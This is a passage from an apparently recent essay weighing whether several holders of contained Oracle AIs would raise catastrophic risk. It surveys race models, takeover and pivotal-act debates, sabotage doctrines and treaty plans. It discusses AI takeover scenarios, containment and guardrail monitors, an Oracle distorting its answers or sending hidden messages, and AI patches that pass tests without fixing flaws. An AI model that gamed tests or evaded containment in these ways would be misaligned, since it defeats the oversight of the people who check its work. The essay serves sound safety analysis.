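The row for three labs is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and the other rows follow from it. The model is therefore not independent evidence for a risk as high as 75%. It does show that adding two labs can turn a slow race into one at the maximum possible speed. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed danger of its own, some labs slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

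The same model counts against the idea that more time means more risk. If the three labs followed a common rule, they would take 69 months to make the same progress, and the risk would drop from 75% to 6%. It would drop because safety research continues throughout, and in Gan's figures a year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. If safety research achieved nothing, going slowly would only prolong the exposure.

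So whether more time raises the risk depends on how the holders use it. Studying a contained Oracle for two years, with nobody acting on its more dangerous answers, might reduce the danger. But if five companies each spent those years extending their Oracle's powers a little further, the risk would follow the table at the start of this section much more closely.

Great danger can also make rivals more careful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At levels in between, either can happen.

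This result is encouraging, but it assumes that firms know how dangerous their technology is. Two laboratories that both underestimate the danger would behave like the model's firms do when the risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, by contrast, ignorance was safest, partly because each team chose its precautions once and could not respond to what the others did.

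All these models assume that competitors calculate carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play such a race. In each round, a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

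The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that those who disliked risk would make fewer unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. An exploratory analysis of 338 players suggested that they were reacting to each other, as they were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

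The researchers found this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so it needs another experiment to confirm it. The players risked only their own winnings. Every race had two players, so the experiment provides no evidence about races with more players. But if people do copy a rival's recklessness, one careless holder among five could raise the risk from all the others.

### How soon others catch up

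The formula works for any number of holders, but in practice the number is likely to change over time. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor gains that ability.

His reasons are that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Over time, this lets weaker and weaker actors build an AGI with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors agreed to hold back, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

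Yudkowsky concludes that an actor cannot win by building something weak and safe. His recurring example is Facebook's AI research laboratory, whose leaders he accuses of disdaining talk of AGI safety. He argues that even if a cautious developer in the lead restricted its own system perfectly, Facebook would still destroy the world six months later. He therefore thinks that whoever is ahead must perform a pivotal act while only one or a few actors have AGI.

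The claim makes a large difference to the calculated risk. Suppose the risk is again an illustrative 1% a month per actor, and the five followers arrive at equal intervals, the last at the end of the second year. By then the six actors will have had the capability for a combined 72 months, and the total risk is 51.5%, compared with 21.4% for a leader that stayed alone. A year later, the total risk with six actors is 76.5%.

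Yudkowsky does not derive the figures of two years and five actors, and Oracles might spread more slowly than he expects. A leader could keep its methods secret, or governments could control the chips. If a new follower arrived only every two years, the leader would be alone for the first two years, but the risk by the end of that period would still be 21.4%. But an Oracle could also spread much faster than the ability to build one, because a thief could copy the finished system without repeating the research.

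## Whether several holders could restrain one another

One holder's mistake ends the world only if the other holders can neither stop it nor repair the damage. If each of five holders has a 1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe, and none can stop another's, the total risk over two years is 70%. If the other four can stop nine out of ten catastrophes, the risk falls to 11%, which is lower than the 21% for a lone holder. Rivals who were good at restraining one another would therefore be safer than a monopoly, so the 2018 claim holds only if they are bad at it.

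### The case for many powerful AIs

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that multipolar outcomes are probably safer for humanity than unipolar ones. They imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will share those values, and the two philosophers would rather humanity had those advocates than depended on a single AI.

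The argument depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect humanity. Among ten AIs with independent values, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, a 26% chance that at least two are, and a 7% chance that at least three are. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one if two aligned AIs are enough, but more dangerous if it takes three.

They suggest that a minority could be enough because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might do the same among AIs that need allies. But they admit that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs fought a long war. If such wars were likely enough, the single gamble would be the better choice.

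The AIs in this argument seek power, plan strategically and improve themselves. A contained Oracle cannot do any of this in the outside world, so the organisations that hold the Oracles would be the ones competing or forming coalitions. This strengthens the argument in one way, because far more than a tenth of companies and governments want humanity to survive. But a contained Oracle, unlike an aligned AI that was free to act, would defend people only if its holder asked how to do it and then carried out the answer.

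### Attack time, defence time and lag

Most of *The Polarity Problem* is about whether the first powerful AI could eliminate the rest. In the simplest model, the first AI prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can, but the second starts later. If $A$ is the time an attack takes, $D$ the time a defence takes and $L$ the second AI's lag, the attack succeeds when

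$$A < L + D.$$

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the second AI lags the first by 15, the second AI is safe 12 days before the attack comes. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the attack comes 54 days before the second AI can begin its defence.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had raised a related difficulty in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on controlling Oracles. A balance of power requires actors of similar power, and the faster the technology improves, the more advantage a small lead in time gives. If one laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival and Oracles double in ability every two years, the leader's Oracle is about 19% better than the rival's. If they double every month, it is 64 times as good.

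Progress may also speed up. In an example of Bostrom's that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to become superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would have a superintelligence while its rival's AI was still three months away from driving most of its own improvement.

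In the simple model, the speed of this process makes no difference because both AIs go through it, so it cancels out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this follows from their assumption that a completed defence always works, however strong the attacker is. That assumption seems wrong for Oracles, because a defence designed by a weak Oracle may not stop a weapon designed by a much stronger one.

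Each extra rival makes total victory harder. If an attacker has an independent 80% chance of disabling each rival in time, it has only a 41% chance of disabling all four. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has good reason to defend itself first, since someone else may be preparing an attack. This is more reassuring about conquest than about an engineered virus or a misaligned AI that someone releases by mistake, because the holder responsible for such a release doesn't have to defeat its rivals one by one.

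The model leaves out bargaining, although both sides would usually lose less from a deal than from a fight. To justify this omission, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who identified conditions under which rational opponents fight anyway. The opponents may have reasons to lie about their strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. If the weaker AI makes concessions, the stronger one can accept them and attack later.

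Oracle holders have better ways to keep promises. Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, and governments can let in inspectors. Even so, *The Polarity Problem* does not recommend more AI projects. Additional projects shorten the lag, but they also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such AIs and to find and disable the dangerous ones.

### Obedient AIs in many hands

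Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, is much more pessimistic about having many AIs, even though he assumes that they will do as they are told. His argument in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (2024) has four steps:

1. The first general AIs will probably follow their owners' orders, because obedience is easier to build than good values and because the people in charge like power.
2. The first owner probably won't stop everyone else from building one. That would take sabotage followed by constant surveillance, and might start a nuclear war.
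3. More and more people will therefore control AIs that can improve themselves.
4. Eventually somebody will tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over.

Herd doubts that better network security would prevent the last step. The AI could build robot factories in secret, underground or even far from Earth, and stay there until it had a weapon that the others could not stop. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

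The argument applies to Oracles more easily than the one about power-seeking AIs, because the danger comes from the people who give the orders. A holder would have to release its Oracle to follow Herd's plan exactly, but it could instead ask the Oracle for the factory designs and build the factories itself.

One commenter under the post thought the argument contradicted itself, because if whoever attacks first wins, the first owner could also have stopped everyone else, and step 2 cannot be as hard as Herd thinks. Someone who replied conceded this but pointed out that a successful attack can still be bloody, so a reluctant owner might put it off until a worse owner had the same power. Another commenter thought attackers have such a large advantage only in biotechnology, and doubted that whoever goes first would win in every other field.

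A third commenter pointed out that every participant would have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as a winner-take-all contest would obviously end in disaster, and cooperating would not, each AI should tell its owner so. This is a strong reply for Oracles, since giving advice is the one thing a contained Oracle can do. But Fearon's problem would remain: five holders might all learn that they would be better off cooperating, but also that none of them could check whether the other four were doing so.

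In the same thread, Herd noted that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. A commenter answered that more powers might mean more deterrence, because everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. Such an alliance can deter a country that wants to survive and whose attack everyone can trace. It does less to stop a laboratory that releases an AI in good faith, or a group that spreads a virus anonymously.

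After two days of discussion, Herd added that none of the suggestions seemed workable to him. He thought humanity could survive, but not indefinitely, if a few governments each controlled a superintelligent AI, and he hoped the governments would see the danger, ban further development and share the benefits. He didn't say how many years humanity could survive. He largely agrees with the 2018 claim if "a significant amount of time" means decades, but he may not if it means two years.

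### When defence keeps up: software

Much of the disagreement between Herd and his critics is about whether defenders can keep up with attackers when both have equally good AI. The answer may change as AI improves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on conflicts in which extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

For example, an attacker and a defender might each have an AI that searches a program with 100 flaws. Both AIs have the same probability of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw its AI finds. The attacker gets in if its AI finds at least one flaw that the defender's AI missed.

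| Chance that each AI finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

The defender gains from better AI only when almost no flaws are left to find, and only if it repairs flaws as fast as it finds them. If it repairs only nine in ten, the attacker in the last row is again almost certain to get in.

AI is now finding flaws in real software in bulk. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the number of flaws newly recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

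The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at 1.4%, which is good news for defenders because it means attackers have not become better at using each new flaw. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, to about 1,400. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws but also found an increase. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that they counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025.

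Some of these attacks start from the defenders' own repairs. When a company publishes one, anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one, find the flaw and attack computers that have not yet installed the repair. Google's researchers think AI is making this faster.

The holder of the strongest model can try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic is trying this through Project Glasswing, which offers its frontier models to security researchers so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that after seven months the project had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349. Of those listed, 5,276 were real and distinct, and the ledger marked 217 as fixed. At that rate, fixing the remaining 5,059 would take more than thirteen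 years.

Language models now find possible software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But by October, the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Many reports are also wrong. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

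AI has been less reliable at repairing software flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Often they blocked only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to check and install their patches.

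So far, attackers have made little use of the backlog. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Today's criminals have limited time and can often get in by easier means. A holder whose Oracle could write a working attack for every unrepaired flaw would not have those limits. If repairs take years and a rival laboratory is only months behind, the head start may end long before the repairs are done.

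### Why biology may be harder to defend

A company can copy a repaired program to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update human bodies that way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in biology because a germ copies itself while defenders are still working on a cure, and many viruses have none. If an engineered virus starts with one person and infections double every three days, about a million people will have caught it after 60 days and about a billion after 90. An Oracle might design a vaccine within hours of the first case, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

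Some measures, such as masks and better air filters, would slow a germ's spread and can be prepared before defenders know what the germ will be. But these measures have to be in place before the attack, and a holder has little reason to spend heavily on protecting the public from a weapon that may never exist. The premise that other holders could not repair the damage is therefore much more plausible for a virus than for an attack on a regularly updated web browser.

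Power grids and water systems fall in between. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators may leave flaws in them unpatched for years or decades, because the systems must keep running or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

### Restraint by threat

Holders who cannot block an attack might still deter it. The great powers can already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, according to Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

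They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the AI, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its computers and power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. A state that expects this has little to gain from racing. It could try to build underground, but that can take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

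Hendrycks and colleagues share the 2018 commenter's fear of what happens without such restraint. They warn that states might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and they call it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do so. If five powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 41%.

If any rival can sabotage a project, the most worried holder decides whether it goes ahead, rather than the most optimistic one. This is much safer if the project is dangerous, but the unilateralist's curse then applies to sabotage, because the most frightened state might bomb a harmless data centre and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce this danger by agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, allowing inspections and building large data centres far from cities.

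MAIM is better suited to stopping Oracles still in training than to restraining the use of finished ones, because training takes large, visible facilities a long time. A holder could keep copies of a finished Oracle in many places, and an outside observer could hardly tell a question about a vaccine from a question about a weapon. Destroying the computers would not remove answers the holder had already written down. MAIM could therefore do more to prevent a state from becoming a holder than to restrain existing holders.

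The standoff also depends on rational states that can trace an attack to its source, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace. Private companies cannot lawfully sabotage each other, so five companies in one country would need their government to restrain them. The standoff's designers see it as a way to gain time for states to agree on better verification, and do not intend it to last for decades.

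### Restraint by treaty

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a plan for such an agreement in July 2026. The essayist Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan is a scenario of what would happen if the United States made only good choices while other countries behaved as they normally do.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, although they don't trust each other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the two governments can control the supply. They trace the existing chips through customer records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The project estimates they could find 98.5% of all chips. They would move these to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect what the other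 was doing.

Both countries then raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using them to work on alignment and other problems. Meanwhile, the AIs stay inside guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything these AIs do.

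This scenario is close to a direct counterexample to the 2018 claim. Several companies keep contained and very capable AIs for about a decade and sell access to them worldwide, and the world survives. The countries also allow the fastest AI-driven growth only in special zones where everyone can monitor it, so that nobody can secretly turn an answer such as a cancer cure into a weapon. But no company in the scenario can decide on its own to release its AI or escape inspection. If "holder" means an independent decision-maker, the plan has very few holders, although many companies own the machines.

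Alexander names several weaknesses. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and he cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Either side might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips. The project calculates that a secret programme with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage, but that figure depends on how quickly training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given AI halved every year, the hidden chips could do after six years what the entire original stock could do at the start. Eventually, dangerous AIs might run on university computers, and inspectors could not find them all.

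*Superintelligence Strategy* gives three reasons to doubt agreements to stop: militaries want exactly the abilities that a moratorium would ban, a treaty nobody can verify is ineffective, and states will break their promises unless someone threatens force. Plan A answers the second, since inspection is its main feature. The first and third still apply, because detecting a violation does not stop it. A government that found a secret data centre would have to threaten something, and sabotage is one of the few threats that would work quickly enough. MAIM needs inspections too, so that states don't attack the wrong target. The two proposals would probably work better together.

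Both would take years to set up properly. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology alone would take one to two years. If Oracles became powerful before then, their holders would have to restrain one another with whatever laws, spies and personal contacts they already had.

### Several companies with strong models since 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies have had strong language models since 2023, and the world has not ended. If five holders had each run an independent 1% monthly risk of catastrophe over the three years to the end of 2026, the chance of avoiding one would have been only 16%. Survival would be about six times as likely if the models posed no such risk, so it is useful evidence about those models, even allowing for the fact that only survivors can do the calculation.

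It would count against the 2018 claim only if the models were powerful enough for the claim to cover them, and they do not yet outperform all the world's scientists and engineers combined. A narrower ability might also be enough for a catastrophe, and the models are closer to that. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards against bioweapons already did better than experts on numerous virology tests. But passing a test is much easier than making and spreading a virus, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

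The companies have also turned their models into agents instead of keeping them contained, which is the step that the claim's defenders fear most with a powerful Oracle. So the years since 2023 show that several organisations can release weaker systems without ending the world. People who expect the danger to rise steeply with ability would have predicted this too.

The period provides even less evidence about whether rivals can restrain each other, because no company has had to stop another company's AI from causing a catastrophe. The nearest thing to a test is software security, where defenders often found the flaws first, but most of the flaws on Anthropic's ledger were still open in November 2026.

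## What a sole holder could do in a few months

Containment research studies whether people can keep an Oracle in its box. If the 2018 claim is right that several holders would end the world, the first holder also has to remove the danger before anyone else has an Oracle. Its box only has to hold until then, so containment that would fail after ten years might be good enough. But even perfect containment wouldn't help a laboratory that used its whole lead to test the box.

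If a holder takes a time $t_q$ to find a useful question, $t_c$ to check the answer and $t_a$ to act on it, and is ahead of the next organisation by a time $L$, its plan works only if

$$t_q+t_c+t_a<L.$$

Suppose a holder has a 26-week lead and needs 2 weeks to find the right question, 10 to check the answer and 20 to build what it describes. That takes 32 weeks, so the holder finishes six weeks late. Even if the Oracle made the first step instant, the holder would still finish four weeks late.

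### Short step, long path

Wei Dai and Armstrong argued about this on LessWrong in 2012. Armstrong wanted a serious attempt to find out whether Oracles could work, and Dai asked how a successful one would lead to a good future. Armstrong doubted that anybody would learn to build an AI with human values in time, so he wanted to explore several other routes. This doubt was his main disagreement with the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An Oracle might help researchers design an aligned AI, or its existence might persuade people to take the problem seriously. He was also interested in whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think.

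Dai thought it would be much easier to turn an Oracle into a misaligned AI than an aligned one, because alignment would still require somebody to solve ethics, and he couldn't see how an Oracle would help with that. Pushing for Oracles therefore seemed dangerous to him unless the developers kept their work secret.

Armstrong replied that he only wanted projects that would otherwise build a dangerous AI to build an Oracle instead, and he saw no drawback in that. Dai asked why it mattered whether an Oracle came first if misaligned AIs followed immediately. Once the knowledge spread, Dai argued, some people would fail to contain their Oracles, and others would deliberately modify theirs to act on their own initiative.

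Armstrong agreed that wide ownership would be a disaster. He wrote that it would not work to say that Oracles are extremely dangerous unless properly contained and then add "let's let everyone have one!" But he thought the first Oracle, unlike a genie, would give people time to act. They would realise that superintelligence was possible and still be alive to do something about it. The Oracle's holder could also experiment by asking for an idea, testing it and asking again, whereas someone who builds a free-acting aligned AI has to get the theory right the first time.

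Dai then asked how much time would pass between the first successful Oracle and the first misaligned AI. He said he might be underestimating it, especially if a military project came first, although he doubted that armed forces were any better at network security. Armstrong gave no figure, but answered that Oracles would help most if AI improved at a medium speed, because a very fast improvement would leave no time for experiments, and if AI improved slowly, people would have moved on from Oracles before it became dangerous.

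Dai would have preferred researchers to decide which experiments they needed and build a limited AI for each, since a general Oracle seemed an unnecessary risk. He also thought Armstrong's advice might have a drawback, because some projects should be told not to build a general AI at all. Another participant feared that developers who followed a set of Oracle guidelines would believe they had solved the problem, which might be worse than never noticing it. Armstrong said that in his experience, getting such developers to admit there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle.

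Whether Dai or Armstrong was right depends largely on how long one organisation remains the sole holder of an Oracle. If that lasts a week, Dai's objection succeeds, because nobody can complete the long path in that time. If it lasts three years, Armstrong's experiments could be very valuable. At six months, the answer depends on how much an Oracle can shorten the path.

### Questions worth asking

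Armstrong's *Contest* of 2019 was partly an attempt to find out. It offered \$1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful to put to either of two kinds of Oracle. A counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only if nobody sees its answer, and a low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a short list.

*Results of \$1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020) announced that Dai had won the \$350 prize for the counterfactual Oracle. Armstrong thought the best suggestions used the Oracle to report what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. For example, Dai proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI alignment forum during a future period. If an erasure hid the Oracle's answer, people would write their posts as usual, and a program would score the Oracle by how closely its text resembled the most popular ones.

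This idea suits a holder with little time. Suppose a team asks for the research it would do over the next month, and each answer has a 1% chance of being erased. If the answer isn't erased, the team gets a month's work at once and can ask for the following month's, which will build on it. In 100 questions the team can expect one erasure, after which it must do that month's work itself. If each of the other 99 questions takes a day, the team gets more than eight years of its own research in a little over four months.

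The true gain would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. People need more than a day to understand a month's research. The Oracle would also have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, and only about one answer in a hundred would be tested against reality. A mistake in the third month could mislead the work in every later month. Even if all the predictions were right, the team would get only what it could have discovered for itself, so the method would speed up a good research programme but would not fix a bad one.

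Dai shared the other \$350 prize with an entrant called William_S. In Dai's entry, the Oracle tells the police where on Earth to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress, giving a location and what to search there, such as a basement or a browser history. If the police find evidence, they investigate whoever it implicates and reward the Oracle according to how serious the crime was. Dai thought this could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps for reducing existential risk.

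A sole holder might use such a system to look for secret AI laboratories. The holder would need police who could search anywhere in the world, which no company or government has. The list of answers the Oracle could choose from, which is meant to be short, would also be very long. If the Oracle could name any ten-metre square on the Earth's surface and any of 16 places to look within it, each answer would carry about 46 bits, compared with about 10 bits for picking one company from a list of a thousand.

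William_S wanted to use the Oracle to help design an aligned AI. The holder lists possible lines of criticism of its plan, and the Oracle picks one. Researchers spend equal time on that one and on another chosen at random, and they reward the Oracle if its choice was more useful. This could shorten Dai's long path, because finding one fatal flaw early could save months. But the Oracle can only choose from criticisms the researchers have already thought of.

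The remaining \$300 went to ideas that did not quite work. Half of that was for the discovery that overlapping predictions could carry messages back from a future misaligned AI. Evan Hubinger received \$50 for proposing that, after an erasure, a person answer the question while consulting the Oracle about smaller parts of it. The Oracle learns to answer as well as a person with an Oracle's help, which could let it handle harder and harder questions.

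Dai worried that the Oracle might distort its answers to the smaller questions to make the main answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding it only if erasures hid those answers too, but Dai pointed out that people would then have to answer every question themselves. If each question leads to ten smaller ones, for five levels, that makes 111,111 questions. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also won \$50 for a critique of the entry.

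Dai also asked Armstrong whether entrants should assume a world otherwise much like today's or one with "lots of other almost-as-capable AIs around". Armstrong replied that the ideal entry would be very useful and completely safe under minimal assumptions, but that in practice there would be a trade-off. He did not choose between the two worlds, though the value of most entries depends on which one is assumed. A sole holder who could do eight years of research in four months would have an enormous advantage, but if four rivals could do the same, everyone's dangerous projects would speed up too.

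### Later plans for Oracle-like systems

Hubinger later led *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which develops the same use of a predictor, which is to produce the alignment research that people would otherwise have to do. It argues that choosing carefully what to ask is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. The limit to slightly superhuman work is important for a holder in a hurry, because it rules out asking for a finished superintelligence or a weapon far beyond human understanding.

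Hubinger and his colleagues expect other developers to exist. They examine whether predictors can compete with riskier designs in cost and ability, since a safe design protects nobody if other laboratories won't use it.

Bengio's "Scientist AI", the question-answering system with no goals of its own, would also have to operate among other people's AIs. He and his colleagues want it to speed up research, including research on AI safety, and to serve as a guardrail for agents built despite the risks. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will do harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. As with containment, the agent's owner has to choose to use the guardrail, and the most reckless owners are the least likely to do so.

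Neither plan requires a monopoly. Either plan could make a careful developer safer and improve its research, but the developer would still have to persuade or compel everyone else to be careful.

### Pivotal acts

MIRI wrote down a plan for a developer with a lead in 2017. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, quoted it in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). The plan works backwards from a good long-term future:

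1. People need a stable period in which to decide carefully what they want that future to be.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which any new AGI might destroy the world.
3. This takes some new technology, which an early AGI could help to develop by doing a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
4. The AGI should be aligned and have no more ability than those tasks require.
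5. Its developers need a large enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.

MIRI did not think any existing project met its conditions. According to Bensinger, by 2022 MIRI's leaders thought AGI would probably arrive before their own alignment research was ready.

A pivotal act is a single action that would end the acute risk period. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes and partly accepts Yudkowsky's argument that there are no weak pivotal acts. A weak pivotal act would have to use an AI weak enough to be safe whatever its goals, stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and be something people couldn't already do without the AI. Yudkowsky thinks no act meets all three conditions, because any AI powerful enough to control what everybody else builds is powerful enough to be dangerous.

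He gives burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI, as an example of a sufficient act. He considers having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter insufficient, because it might improve public debate but would not stop a rival laboratory six months later.

An Oracle is a partial exception, because its box is supposed to make it safe however intelligent it is. But the box does not make its answers safe to carry out, so a cautious holder can use only designs that people can check.

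Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. People could never have found such a proof on demand, but they can check each step. A sole holder's best hope is a pivotal act that is also far easier to check than to find. Machines that destroy chips probably don't qualify, because their safety depends on everything they might do in the outside world.

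Even limiting a task might not make it safe. In the discussion quoted above, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that a limited task was easier to specify than human values in general. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" leaves "undesirable side effects" largely undefined, while "what this agent wants" might have a short mathematical definition. Yudkowsky answered that people do not have a neat set of preferences for a machine to find. He thought it much harder to train an AI to work out what humanity ultimately wants than to make it accept limits and correction. If Kosoy is right, MIRI's order of work is wrong, and a holder would gain little time by choosing a limited task.

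### The case against planning one

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that it is unsafe for one AI or one organisation to change the world's course alone, and concludes that nobody should plan to. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone's chips, other laboratories will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, and will rush to take drastic action first. So the plan could shorten the lead it relies on.

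Another problem is that the laboratory would have to recruit staff willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders. Its chief executive would then have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory, for what that employee sees as the greater good.

Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that whoever builds the first AGI must use it to stop everybody else. A developer will probably have other startling abilities to demonstrate before then, and could show them to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders could help regulate the technology.

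Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. One imagined result is an "immune system" against rogue AI, with a much more secure internet and devices that can disable computers with electromagnetic pulses. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies built different parts and agreed to install them. Critch admits the coordination would be very hard, and claims only that the process is safer and more practical than a single act.

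Yudkowsky replied under the post that the alternative sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening any sufficient plan would be. Another commenter said that such a device would in practice resemble a missile, so a false alarm could mean firing one into another country.

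Other critics doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. Laboratories had shown that they could make germs more dangerous, and the world had not banned such research, even though everybody understands the danger of a plague. One critic thought a laboratory acting alone was many times more likely to carry out a pivotal act than the world's governments acting together, even allowing for the hostility that Critch describes. About a year later, the critic conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work than expected.

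But acting alone might not be easier, because burning the chips once would not be enough. Governments would treat whoever did it as an enemy and then rebuild the factories. To stop them, the holder would need to defeat their armed forces, control what people believe, or leave behind machines that kept destroying chips for years. A commenter concluded that any real pivotal act would require the AI's developers to become a world government. A participant had heard a suggestion that avoids this by copying trustworthy people into computers and letting them think for a thousand years. To fit that into six months, the copies would have to run 2,000 times as fast as a human brain.

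The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected to looking for one decisive action at all. He argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, and that heroic firefighters matter only when most of them have failed. Bensinger replied that this rule of thumb doesn't help people recognise exceptions, and that AGI may well be one because a single failure could be final.

Much of this argument also depends on the length of the lead. One commenter imagined that the second project is a day behind the first and has got alignment wrong. The leading developer could not brief a government and wait for it to act within a day, so the developer would have to act alone or accept the result. With a lead of five years, Critch's process looks clearly better, because there is time to demonstrate, negotiate and build. A six-month lead is awkward because the monitoring technology for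 Plan A would take one to two years, by Scott Alexander's estimate. Even if the holder began talks on the first day, it would need rivals to hold back voluntarily for at least six months after its lead ran out.

A holder might also avoid planning a pivotal act but take one if the opportunity arose. Another commenter proposed this as a norm, arguing that a rule against pivotal acts would restrain only the well-intentioned, because people who want to seize power would ignore it. But holders would have to judge their own intentions, and few people who have seized power thought theirs were bad.

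### When the holder is the danger

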